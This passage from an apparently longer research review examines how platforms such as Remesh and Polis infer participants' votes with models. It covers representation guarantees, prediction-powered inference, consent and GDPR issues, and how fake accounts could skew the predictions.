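Missing votes and wrong answers did more harm together than either did alone. The wrong answers were milder than the errors of a typical vote inference model, because the researchers changed answers at random and at a lower rate.

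Their guarantee against wrong answers doesn't transfer to inferred votes either. It relies on asking the same question repeatedly, 32 times in one example from the Uber consultation, so that occasional mistakes average out. This can work for people, who may press the wrong button once and the right one next time, but a model given the same votes and text will generally repeat its mistake.

### Comparing selection rules on Remesh data

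Hafid and colleagues tested whether rules based on representation help in practice by comparing approximate versions of justified and balanced justified representation with bridging, popularity, a diversity rule and random selection. They also designed *DiverseBJR*, which follows the balanced rule but breaks ties in favour of statements that attract different supporters and avoids near-duplicates where possible.

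On the two most controversial questions, short slates chosen by the representation rules left far fewer people without a statement they agreed with than slates of the most popular statements did. DiverseBJR was usually the best rule for slates of two or three statements. Selecting the most popular statements did about as badly as random selection, or worse, because popular statements often had the same supporters. On longer slates, the diversity rule sometimes did better than the two standard representation rules, although it doesn't guarantee representation to any group.

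On the other four questions, five random statements left fewer than 5% of participants unrepresented. Rounding the inferred votes may partly explain this, because it can turn weak predicted support into near-unanimous agreement. A slate could then satisfy justified representation in the data but leave many people unrepresented in reality.

In their check on British data with complete votes, popularity beat the representation rules when there was only one place. This surprised the researchers, but it follows from the definitions. With one place, the most popular statement always leaves the fewest people unrepresented, whereas justified representation restricts the choice only if everyone approves of the same statement. The researchers' versions of the representation rules filled a place at random when nobody was entitled to it. A platform should fill such places by popularity or coverage instead.

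### Letting a language model write the slate

The best statement for a group may be one that nobody submitted, so generative social choice uses a language model to write new ones. Revel and Pénigaud point out that language models in such systems also supply the votes that decide between the statements.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced balanced justified representation for this purpose. To choose five statements for 100 people, the paper's process first looks for a statement that a group of 20 would all rate as highly as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people predicted to rate it highest, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

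If the model writes and predicts perfectly, the result is always fair. Suppose 20 people would all give some statement a 5, but each of them gives their assigned statement less than 5. When the process assigned a statement to the first of these people, all 20 were still available. A perfect model would therefore have found a statement that at least 20 people would rate 5 or higher, and everyone assigned in that round would have rated theirs at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

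GPT-4o predicted participants' ratings fairly well. The researchers gave it each participant's written views on abortion and ratings of four statements, then asked it to predict a fifth rating on a scale from 0 to 6. The average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

Fish and colleagues then generated a slate of five statements from 100 Americans' answers and asked 100 other people to rate them. The researchers divided these people equally among the statements so as to maximise the average rating, and 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a second slate of five statements, which GPT-4o wrote in a single step. The largest group with a common complaint against the first slate had five members, fewer than the 20 needed for a violation. However, the check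 considered only the five statements on the second slate as alternatives.

These are real ratings, so they are much stronger evidence than a test on predicted votes, although a local dispute would be a harder test than abortion.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, show how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If no predicted rating is off by more than *β*, a group whose members would all give the same statement a rating of *θ* will include someone who rates their assigned statement at least *θ* − 2*β*. The error counts twice because the model may underrate the statement the group wants and overrate the one a member is assigned. The researchers prove that no method can give a better guarantee with predictions of this quality.

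If every prediction is within one point of the true rating, 20 people who would all rate a statement 5 are guaranteed only that one of them gets a statement they would rate 3. The theorem uses the largest error, not the average, so GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 does not establish even this guarantee. On a scale from 0 to 6, a single three-point error would remove it. On a yes-or-no scale, any wrong prediction is off by the full width of the scale, so the earlier bound, which depends on how many predictions are wrong, is more informative for agreement votes.

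Mistakes in writing statements instead increase the size a group needs to be sure of a place. If the model's statements attract only 80% as many supporters as the best possible ones, a group has to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large, or 25 people instead of 20.

Boehmer and colleagues found much smaller violations in simulations than these worst cases allow. They also tested a practical version on drug reviews and on comments by 41 participants in the Bowling Green conversation. This version did better than four alternatives, but a separate GPT-4o prompt, not the participants, supplied the ratings used to judge the results. Even by these ratings, 5% of the alternative statements checked for Bowling Green revealed a violation. The process took 31 to 65 minutes per dataset, which is too long for a live dialogue.

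### Asking more questions or inferring more answers

Collecting enough data for good predictions can also take a lot of participants' time. People in the abortion study spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey, long enough to complete 195 to 260 voting exercises at the pace Remesh expects. That would cover most of a 300-statement dialogue, so if the statements already exist, it may be quicker to ask people directly. Writing does let people explain their views, and the model can use those explanations to predict ratings of statements that don't exist yet.

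In a very large consultation, organisers could ask a random sample of people about every statement. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) proves that the sample size needed for a strong form of justified representation grows roughly with *k*⁴ and only with the logarithm of the number of statements, and does not depend on the size of the population. This could work for a list of 50 proposals, but no one would vote on all 4,366 statements in Eurhope.

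A few well-chosen votes can make inference much safer. If everyone votes on the selected statements, the model can no longer invent support for the slate. The term *ke* disappears from the earlier bound, which becomes 1/*k* + *e*. For 300 people, 300 statements and five places, with at most 20% wrong predictions on each statement, the options compare as follows:

| Votes collected | Votes per person | Smallest group sure of representation |
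|---|---|---|
| 12 random votes each | 12 | no guarantee |
| 12 random votes, then the selected five | up to 17 | 40% |
| Every statement | 300 | 20% |

The five extra votes would take about 30 to 40 seconds, while voting on everything would take at least half an hour. The guarantees hold only if the slate still passes the test after the new votes replace the predictions. If it fails, the organisers have to choose another slate and collect votes again. Even if it passes, a group of up to 40% could go unrepresented, because the model may have failed to predict its members' support for a statement that is not on the slate.

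## Checking a selection with real votes

The simplest check on a selection is to let people vote on it. The platform uses inferred votes only to make a shortlist, and participants in a final vote then judge every statement on it. Two projects on Remesh worked this way, one with the American public and one with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

### The American policy process

OpenAI funded the American project through its Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. Konya, Schirch and colleagues used the money to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts.

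Each topic needed three dialogues. In the first, 250 or 300 people learned about the issue and wrote their views. GPT-4 then drafted clauses from the statements with the best inferred support. Experts, including doctors and UN staff, revised the draft, and another 250 or 300 people commented on it in the second dialogue. In the third, about 1,000 new people read the finished policy, along with earlier participants' reasons for and against it, and said whether they supported each clause and the policy as a whole. Recruiting participants cost between $9,544 and $12,000 per topic.

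| Topic | Support for the policy | Lowest support in any of 19 demographic groups | Support for single clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | 63–81% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | 76–94% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | 64–95% |

The researchers chose vaccines to test whether the process could handle a politically divisive subject. The vaccine policy had the support of 87% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 72% of Republicans.

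Using new voters made these figures more trustworthy, because the chance errors that helped a statement get selected could not also inflate its measured support.

The vote also showed that some clauses had weak support. Doctors had asked for a ranking of medical sources, from medical society guidelines at the top to individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. Only 64% of voters supported the resulting clause, the second-lowest figure in the medical policy. But the vote was the last step, so the clause stayed in. A final vote can work as a filter only if organisers set a minimum level of support beforehand and remove any clause that falls below it.

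Support for the medical policy may also be lower among Americans in general. Of the people who voted on it, 31% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. The policy had 87% support among the excited and 54% among the concerned. Konya, Schirch and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as 10 points lower than they measured, and reweighting their figures to match Pew's gives about 66%. Correcting for education alone would add one or two points, because the sample had too many people without a college education, who liked the policy less. In *The Future of Policy Making*, an article on Remesh's website, Noesi (2024) asks whether the policies reflected the public's will and answers with "a resounding YES", but gives the support figures without the warning that they may be too high.

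The results are weak evidence of whether the inferred votes were accurate, because both the text and the voters changed before the final vote. In the first vaccine dialogue, a statement asking the AI to provide links to current vaccine information had an inferred agreement rate of 55%. In the final vote, 92% supported a clause requiring the AI to be open about its sources and include links. The model may have underestimated support for links, but better wording or different voters could also explain the gap. The organisers could have checked by putting some of the participants' original statements on the final ballot.

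### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The other project took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, many people doubted at the time that a constructive joint dialogue was possible.

The organisers therefore began with separate dialogues for Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, about 100 people in total. Participants listed their "red lines", meaning things they would not do themselves or accept from the other side. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared such results with all the groups to build trust.

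About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English. GPT-4 polished the shortlisted statements within a few hours, and native speakers checked the new versions against the originals. Israelis and Palestinians together reviewed the questions before participants saw them, the polished statements before the vote, and the results afterwards.

Discussion between the sides could catch problems that votes would miss. One of the Israeli red lines was "the justification for the attack on October 7". When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators discussed it, some worried that it would forbid any explanation of why the attack happened. They agreed that it ruled out calling the attack morally right but not analysing its causes. A high agreement rate among Israeli Jews would not have shown that the other side might read the phrase differently.

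In the final vote, everyone rated every statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements by preference. For each statement, the organisers calculated the share of each side who agreed or strongly agreed, then reported the lowest of the three shares, so a side with more participants could not outvote the others. The five demands to world leaders had at least 90% agreement on every side, and the five messages to residents of the region had at least 84%.

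Participants ranked a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages highest. It scored 0.88 on the Dowdall score, which gives a statement 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on, and averages the points with equal weight for each side. Anyone who didn't rank the demand first gave it at most 1/2 point, so at least 76% must have ranked it first. The order of the other four is less clear, because they scored between 0.27 and 0.33. Recognising both sides' trauma scored lowest, but it came second under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first places.

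These percentages include only votes that people actually cast, not inferred ones. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues stress that the results don't describe Israelis and Palestinians in general, because the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part. They suggest recruiting a more representative group for future final votes through telephone and in-person interviews.

Readers also can't tell how many statements failed. The joint dialogue covered several topics, but the researchers published results for only two, and only for statements meant for use outside the group. If 30 other statements had failed the vote, the shortlist based on inferred votes would have been poor, but the results for the published ten would look just as good.

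A final vote covers only the exact words on the ballot. The organisers later combined the five demands into a letter to world leaders. The letter also includes the line "the world watches, and history will judge", which is not among the published statements that people voted on. That line is unlikely to have upset anyone, but in a peace negotiation an added sentence could matter a great deal.

### What the missing control groups would have shown

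Neither project had a control group, so the results cannot show how much the inferred votes contributed. Peacebuilders might agree with almost any carefully worded call for peace, and most Americans might accept any sensible list of rules for medical chatbots. The same process without inference, or a few experts working alone, might have done just as well.

The American project could have tested this quite cheaply by making a second policy from statements chosen by raw vote counts, then showing each policy to 1,000 randomly assigned people. If true support were 75% for one and 80% for the other, the difference would be statistically significant about three times in four. The main cost would have been the extra 1,000 voters. A control group would have been much harder to justify for the peacebuilders, since the researchers were trying to help during a war and had few participants.

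### What a final vote leaves out

A final vote can remove unpopular statements from the shortlist but can't recover popular ones that the model left out. Suppose 30 out of 300 statements have at least 60% support in every group, and a model picks a shortlist of 20 that includes 14 of them. The final vote removes the other six, so every remaining statement is popular. But the results don't show that the model left 16 equally qualified statements off the ballot.

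This matters most for the error that max-min agreement magnifies, where a few wrong predictions about a small group lead to the rejection of a statement that everyone likes. The peacebuilder project reduced this risk by taking the union of two bridging lists. Neither project describes testing the statements it rejected.

### Intervals and extra votes near the cut-off

Showing how uncertain each agreement rate is can help organisers avoid dropping good statements. Remesh's explanation of Percent Agree describes a single figure and mentions no uncertainty interval. An organiser who sees 58% for one statement and 61% for another may drop the first, although the difference could easily be noise.

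Organisers who want at least 60% support can use each statement's interval to sort the list. They accept statements whose whole interval is above 60%, reject those whose whole interval is below it, and leave the rest undecided. The interval should come from real votes, because a model's posterior uncertainty can be far too small when its assumptions are wrong.

With 12 votes per statement, this check settles very little. A 95% Wilson interval lies entirely above 60% only if at least 11 of the 12 voters agree, and entirely below it only if three or fewer do, so any result from four to ten agreements is undecided.

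Community Notes has a similar rule. *Community Notes by X*, an online commentary on the system, explains that the software fits its model several times, each time adding extreme ratings from invented raters, to see how much a note's score changes. It uses the lower end of the resulting range to classify a note as helpful and the upper end to reject one. According to Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, the system also shows contributors a tab with ten posts whose notes need more ratings, which is meant to bring in raters with different perspectives.

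A deliberation platform could do the same with statements near the cut-off. If 300 people each cast five more votes, spreading the 1,500 votes over all 300 statements would add five to each. Concentrating them on 20 statements near the cut-off would give each one 75 new votes and a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

With so many undecided statements, the organisers still need a model to choose the 20. This use of inferred votes is fairly safe, because a wrong prediction wastes some voting time but doesn't decide anything by itself. The software should choose voters at random within each group, and the organisers should fix the number of votes in advance. If they stop collecting votes as soon as a statement passes 60%, they will accept some statements because of a lucky run of approvals.

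### Testing a random sample of rejected statements

Extra votes on statements near the cut-off don't help a statement that the model has wrongly put near the bottom. To find out how often the model makes this mistake, the organisers can have everyone vote on a random sample of the rejected statements.

Suppose a platform rejects 280 of 300 statements, then collects real votes on 20 of the rejected ones. If two of the 20 have enough support, the best estimate is that 28 of the 280 do, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about eight to 84. The organisers can shortlist those two straight away. They cannot tell which other rejected statements have enough support, but they know they should collect more votes before relying on the model's ranking.

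If none of the 20 sampled statements has enough support, as many as 37 of the 280 could still be good, at 95% confidence. Testing more statements with fewer voters each would lower this limit. If each of the 300 participants still votes on 20 statements, the platform can test 60 statements with 100 voters each. If none of them passes, at most about 12 of the 280 are good, at the same confidence level. The measured rates are then less exact, with a standard error of up to 5 points, so the organisers may misjudge some statements close to the threshold.

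GPT-4 and human editors will usually have polished the shortlisted statements, so an unedited rejected statement may lose votes just because it has a spelling mistake. For a fair comparison, the organisers should either edit both groups of statements or use the participants' original wording for both. They should also mix the two groups on the ballot without labels.

Organisers could also use these votes to check the model itself. Lequeu and colleagues had to measure distortion using very few held-out votes per statement, so some of what they measured may have been noise. If everyone votes on 20 statements, the organisers can compare the real agreement rate in every group with the prediction.

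### Correcting the predictions with real votes

Real votes can also correct a model's estimates, using a method called prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The platform asks a random sample of participants to vote on a statement. It works out how far off the model's predictions for those people were on average, then adjusts the estimate for the whole group by the same amount:

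estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *ŷ*ᵢ + (1/*n*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ).

The first sum runs over all *N* participants, and *ŷ*ᵢ is the predicted chance that person *i* agrees. The second sum runs only over the *n* people in the sample, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if person *i* agreed and 0 if not.

Suppose a model predicts 70% agreement among 300 people, and the platform asks a random 60 of them to vote. The model's average prediction for these 60 is 72%, but only 36 of them (60%) agree. The predictions were 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 70 − 12 = 58%. This is slightly lower than the sample's 60% because the model predicted slightly more agreement in the sample than in the whole group.

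*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. Newer work extends the idea to other kinds of estimates and to predictions from machine learning.

The method works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as the sample is random. In the late-bus example, 70% of the people who saw the statement agreed, but only half of all participants would. If a model predicts 70% for everyone and the platform checks it against the votes it already has, the average error is zero and the estimate stays at 70%. In a random sample of 60 participants, about 30 would agree. The correction would then be about −20 points, and the estimate would fall to about 50%, the true figure.

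### How many votes the predictions save

A poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than a plain count. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adjusting how much the predictions count:

estimate = share of the sample who agree + *λ* × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the sample).

With *λ* = 1 this is the original method, which gives 58% in the example, and with *λ* = 0 it doesn't use the predictions and gives 60%. The software picks the *λ* that makes the estimate most precise. If the predictions are useless, that *λ* will be close to 0.

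The saving in real votes depends on the model's accuracy. The table shows how many real votes a statement needs for a standard error of 5 points. The figures apply when opinion is evenly split, the model predicts only yes or no, and false agreements and false disagreements are equally common.

| Accuracy of the model | Real votes alone | Original method | Adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 160 | 96 |
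| 70% | 100 | 120 | 84 |
| 75% | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 36 |

Remesh's early model predicted votes correctly about 70 to 80% of the time. At that accuracy, the original method could do slightly worse or slightly better than just counting the real votes, and the adjusted method would need 16 to 36% fewer real votes. That reduction is useful, but far smaller than the one from collecting 3,600 votes and predicting the other 86,400.

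The guarantee in *PPI++* that its intervals improve on those from real votes alone holds only when the sample is large enough. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data, in which the predictions help only if their correlation with the real values exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.13 with 60 votes and 0.5 with six. It is only a rough guide here because yes-or-no votes are not normally distributed. A correlation of 0.5 would correspond to 75% accuracy in the table, so with the six votes that an average statement received in the right-to-assemble dialogue, a typical model might not help.

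*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing in advance how many real votes to collect. According to the paper, researchers who plan a study as if predictions were real data will collect too little real data.

### Using the votes a platform already has

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* describes how the software requests votes at random in live Remesh sessions, so these sessions may already provide suitable samples. Flex sessions and Polis do not provide such samples, because some participants are more likely than others to see a given statement. Versions of the method can correct for unequal chances of voting if those chances are known and none of them is zero.

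The platform cannot simply reuse the votes it trained the model on. A model usually fits its training votes better than new ones, so the measured errors would be too small and the intervals too narrow. Song and colleagues showed this with house-price data. They also found that when prices were missing not at random, every method gave biased results, including the one that used only the observed prices.

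*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use the same votes to train the model and to measure its errors. The software divides the votes into, say, five parts and trains the model five times, leaving out a different part each time. It then measures each trained model's errors on the part that was left out. Zrnic and Candès found that this gives more precise results than permanently setting some of the votes aside.

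Even so, 12 votes per statement are not enough. If the model is 75% accurate, the adjusted method reduces the standard error from about 14 points to 12.5. Bilich and colleagues reported a figure of 1.5 points, but it depended on their model's assumptions, whereas prediction-powered inference measures the errors on each statement.

No deliberation platform appears to use the method. It would be most useful after shortlisting, when extra votes are spread over fewer statements. If 300 people cast five more votes each on 20 statements, with the voters chosen at random, a 75% accurate model would reduce the standard error for each statement from about 6 percentage points to 5. For three equal groups, the standard error within each would still be almost 9 points. Organisers who need to know whether every group agrees should therefore have everyone vote on all 20, which takes two to three minutes.

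## Whether an inferred vote may speak for a participant

Real votes can show that a prediction was wrong, but people may also object to correct predictions. In the transport example, the factor model gave Ben a 12% chance of supporting a car-free centre. Even if he would vote against it, the platform counts him as an opponent without asking him, and he may never find out. Researchers disagree about whether a platform is entitled to do this and what it may do with the result.

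### The case for filling the gaps

Konya and colleagues at Remesh call it unfeasible to ask everyone about every view that matters to a decision. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, which Remesh staff wrote with researchers from nonprofits and universities, argues that important deliberations have usually involved a few people who claimed to represent everyone else, because large groups could not hear one another. The case against letting a model speak for Ben therefore depends partly on who would speak for him otherwise.

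Without an inferred vote, the person who speaks for a citizen is often a politician who has less information about the citizen's views than the model does. Gudiño-Rosero points out that a vote for a party is only an indirect signal of what a citizen thinks about particular policies. Someone who votes for a party because of its climate programme also helps to decide who writes the pension law. The model, by contrast, can draw on a dozen votes that a Remesh participant has cast on the topic at hand.

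Inference can also help give every answer the fair hearing that Ovadya wants. Under random voting, different participants read each statement, and a weak statement may happen to reach the 12 people most likely to approve of it. An accurate model can estimate what all 300 participants think of each statement, which lets the platform compare the statements on equal terms.

Leaving the gaps empty also involves an assumption. In the late-bus example, 70% of the people who voted agreed, but only 50% of all participants would have. An organiser who reports the 70% as the group's opinion assumes that the people who never saw the statement think like those who did. This is probably the best argument for inference, but it only justifies correcting the total, not treating a predicted vote as Ben's own.

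A platform can also handle thousands of statements without inferring any votes. On Psi, small groups each discuss and vote on a few statements, and the statements with the most votes go on to the next round, until all the groups are discussing the same few. But luck matters a great deal in the early rounds. A statement with 60% support would fall short of a majority in a random group of nine about 27% of the time.

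### People who were absent and people who declined

Some researchers want predictions to stand in for people who do not take part at all. Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, studied groups that make a series of decisions under rules meant to stop the same people from always losing. When voters missed rounds, the results became less fair, and people went longer without a decision they approved of. They then gave each absent voter a software delegate trained on that person's preferences, which typically restored fairness to about the level of full participation.

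*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes a much larger exercise that used more than 50,000 AI "personas" to estimate how abstainers would have voted in 363 participatory budgeting and election scenarios. Errors in the estimates changed the outcome more under ordinary majority voting than under voting methods designed to be fairer.

In the framework of Shah and colleagues, absent people consent to being represented by delegating their votes, and each delegate acts for only one person. An abstainer has given no such consent and may have stayed away out of distrust, which *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* lists as one reason people abstain. A predicted vote would override the choice to abstain.

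Most votes missing on Remesh are missing because the software never showed the participant the statement. Guessing someone's vote on a statement they never saw is easier to defend than guessing the vote of someone who read it and pressed "pass". A platform could at least avoid replacing passes with inferred votes. People who quit halfway are a harder case. Some quit because they objected to the whole exercise, but excluding everyone who quit from the estimate would make the remaining group less representative.

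### The case against letting predictions decide

Revel and Pénigaud deny that there is a collective will waiting for someone to measure it. They give an example in which seven people rank three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If only first choices count, A wins, but B wins by nine points to eight if each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second. Both rules are reasonable, and the votes don't show which result is the group's real will. People may also vote differently in public and in secret. So even a perfect model would only predict how participants would have answered on this platform, that day, with this wording.

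Revel and Pénigaud conclude that AI-assisted results can guide public discussion but must not bind anyone. The voting example alone doesn't establish this, because election results also depend on the rules and still bind people. They raise this objection themselves and answer that voters decide what goes on their own ballots and everyone knows that each ballot counts once. Citizens can also hold an official responsible for a bad decision, but not a model. If a government claims to know exactly what the people want, anyone who disagrees appears to oppose the people.

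The complaint about visibility applies mainly to language models that turn thousands of comments into one verdict. Revel and Pénigaud's comparison table lists Polis, Remesh and Community Notes as interpretable. That seems generous to Remesh, because few participants could work out why an embedding changed their predicted vote. The complaint about responsibility applies to all three platforms as well as to the language models.

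Lequeu and colleagues, whose benchmark gives the most detailed evidence of how inference distorts opinion, take a milder position. They call inference essential at this scale, but stress that it attributes preferences to people who never expressed them. They argue that it can only complement a consultation that already has broad and representative participation, and must not become "a substitute for genuine democratic participation". They mention accountability in a footnote and leave the problem to others.

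Polis's developers have also been wary. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Christopher Small and colleagues tested the language model Claude on several tasks. They list vote prediction as an opportunity, as Fish and colleagues note, but also warn about its risks. Three years later, according to *Computing Consensus*, Polis does not use language models, although its developers are still experimenting with them.

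In *Computing Consensus*, the anthropologist Janet Connor raises a deeper objection, which would remain even if every vote were real. She argues that people form opinions in relation to one another, so votes on isolated, anonymous statements produce only "illusions of consensus". One of her examples is a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after a single trial. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, saw "no substantive connections" between the statements Polis labelled as consensus, and thinks that consensus requires people to talk in person. The Israeli and Palestinian project partly meets this objection, because people from both sides discussed the results together.

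### Where advice becomes a decision

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ovadya, who worked with Remesh's researchers on both the 2022 and 2023 papers, writes that a single round of such voting elicits "gut opinions, not considered judgments". Ovadya thinks important decisions also need experts, time and careful moderation, as in a citizens' assembly.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* defines a person's will as something others can observe only through deliberate, voluntary actions whose effect on the future both sides understand. A predicted vote does not meet this standard because it is not an action by the participant. The paper accordingly distinguishes observed will from extrapolated will, but Percent Agree combines the two.

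The remaining disagreement is about how much may be decided from predictions. In "virtual democracy", a line of research that Fish and colleagues describe, a system learns people's preferences in advance and then makes decisions using their predicted votes. Researchers have applied it to self-driving cars, food donations and kidney exchanges. Organisers of a consultation usually have time to ask every participant about five statements, unlike a self-driving car, which must act too quickly for a vote.

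Even an advisory shortlist can bind in practice, because nobody can choose a statement that the model kept off the final ballot. Organisers who shortlist with inferred votes could therefore give authors another way to get their statements onto the ballot, for example by restoring any rejected statement that 20 participants ask for. The model would then influence what the group considers without deciding it alone.

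### What participants and readers should know

Remesh's help page describes Percent Agree as an estimate, but participants are unlikely to see that page, and someone who reads "64% agree with you" will naturally take the figure as a count of people. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, organisers of the Libyan dialogues explained at the start how voting worked and who would receive the results. The paper doesn't mention them telling participants that software would also predict their votes.

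Polis is more open. Its code is public, votes from many conversations can be downloaded, and its group percentages contain no inferred votes. But a participant looking at the opinion map would have no reason to suspect that Polis fills in missing votes with averages to draw it.

A short notice before the first vote would fix much of this: "You will vote on about 12 statements. Software will use your votes, and other people's, to estimate what you think of the rest." The notice should add that each vote affects the predictions for other people. The test in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* requires participants to understand the effect of their own actions, and without this information they don't.

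Readers need to see the cast votes beside the estimate. "Seven of the 12 people who voted agreed; the model estimates 64% for all 300" is hardly longer than "64% agree", and it shows how little evidence there is. The number of votes would be useful even beside the confidence estimate that Bilich and colleagues recommend, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong estimate.

Letting people correct predictions about themselves is difficult. If Ben voted on 12 of 300 statements, he would have 288 predictions to check. The platform could limit this to shortlisted statements and ask for his vote on each before revealing the prediction. If he first reads "you probably oppose this", he may go along with it, or vote the other way out of irritation. His own vote should replace the prediction. If people correct only the errors they happen to notice, the organisers can't use those corrections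 to estimate how often the model is wrong.

Participants could also have the right to refuse inference. The platform would then keep their real votes and leave the rest blank. If the people who refuse are mostly those who distrust the government, the estimate for everyone else will miss a political view, so organisers should publish the number of refusals.

Publishing the model would let outsiders test it. Remesh has described research versions in papers, but a customer reading a percentage can't tell which version produced it. If all the votes were published too, however, a row that includes age, religion and region may identify someone. In a war zone, even a wrong prediction that a person supports the other side could put them in danger. A platform could publish its code, version history and error rates, and show the individual votes only to independent auditors.

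### Inferred opinions under European law

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A vote on a wealth tax would normally reveal one, but a vote on cereal packaging would not.

An August 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (case C-184/20) suggests that the ban can extend to inferred opinions. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required certain people in publicly funded jobs to declare their interests, and the authorities put the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. The court held that Article 9 covers data that can indirectly reveal sensitive information.

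Later rulings make it hard to argue that predictions are too unreliable to count. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In the 2024 case *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else.

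None of these cases involved a model that fills in votes. A 90% prediction that Ben opposes a wealth tax looks much like the deductions the court has covered, but a 52% prediction reveals almost nothing about his view. The court has not said how probable an inference has to be to be covered.

The GDPR applies only to data about identifiable people. An agreement rate for 300 participants is not personal data, but the completed vote matrix may be, even with codes instead of names. A 2025 ruling under a parallel regulation for EU institutions (C-413/23 P) concerned an EU agency that had consulted a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and passed their coded comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that whether coded data are personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the people. The same vote matrix could therefore be personal data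 for an organiser with the recruitment list but not for an outside researcher.

Explicit consent is the most obvious legal basis, but voting on 12 statements is not consent to predictions about 288 others, so the consent request should mention the predictions. Consent is doubtful when an employer asks for it, because staff may not feel free to refuse. This would matter if a company used Remesh to ask staff about trade unions, since Article 9 also protects union membership. Public bodies and researchers may be able to use the exceptions for substantial public interest or for research and statistics, but these depend on further EU or national law.

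People can also demand the correction of inaccurate data under Article 16. European data protection authorities' guidelines on profiling say this covers a profile or score as well as the data behind it. It is less clear what would make an inferred vote inaccurate. If Ben turns out to support the car-free centre, a 12% prediction was not necessarily wrong, since about one in eight people given that prediction should support it. In practice, the platform can settle the matter by recording his actual vote.

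The law covers only organisations in the EU and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so it applies to Make.org but generally not to an American company's dialogue with Americans. The United Nations has legal immunities and follows its own data protection rules instead.

### How fake accounts could change real people's predicted votes

A model learns about each participant from others who vote alike, so a fake account can influence predictions for real people. Take 100 participants who share Ana's views on transport. Ten of them have voted on a plan to sell a public car park, and four agreed. A simple model gives the other 90 a 40% chance of agreeing. Now ten fake accounts copy Ana's usual votes and all support the sale. The model sees 14 agreements in 20 votes and raises the estimate for the other 90 to 70%:

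| | Before the fake accounts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among votes cast | 40% | 70% |
| Estimated agreement among the 100 real people, averaging chances | 40% | 67% |
| The same, rounding each person to yes or no | 4% | 94% |

Inference makes manipulation harder to see and undo, though it doesn't necessarily make the total easier to manipulate, since a plain count of votes moves just as far as the average. The extra support appears in the rows of real people, and deleting the ten fake accounts won't remove it unless the platform also retrains the model. The accounts also don't need to pose as members of a group to raise its estimated support. If many pensioners vote like Ana, the estimate for pensioners rises even though every fake account claims to be 25. In a count of pensioners' votes, only accounts posing as pensioners would make a difference.

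Random assignment of statements makes this much harder. An account that votes on 12 of 300 statements has a 4% chance of seeing the car-park plan, so getting ten votes on it takes about 250 accounts. Organisers would notice that many extra accounts in a session with 300 invited participants, but perhaps not in an open consultation with tens of thousands. Letting people choose which statements to vote on would remove this protection.

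There seems to be no documented case of manipulated inferred votes on Remesh or Polis, so the evidence comes from related systems. Computer scientists have studied fake ratings in recommender systems since the early 2000s. *Community Notes Are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong et al., 2025) simulated X's fact-checking system and found that 5 to 20% of raters, acting strategically, could suppress helpful notes. That system uses a latent factor model, though X's aims and safeguards differ from those of a consultation.

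Automated accounts are also becoming harder to exclude. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Bilich and colleagues had already listed malicious actors among the risks of their system and called for checks on who takes part. A platform that relies on inference should also retrain its model with each cluster of suspiciously similar accounts left out in turn, and see whether the selected statements change. Some clusters will be real people from a campaign group who legitimately agree, so a change in the results is a reason to verify the accounts before removing any votes.
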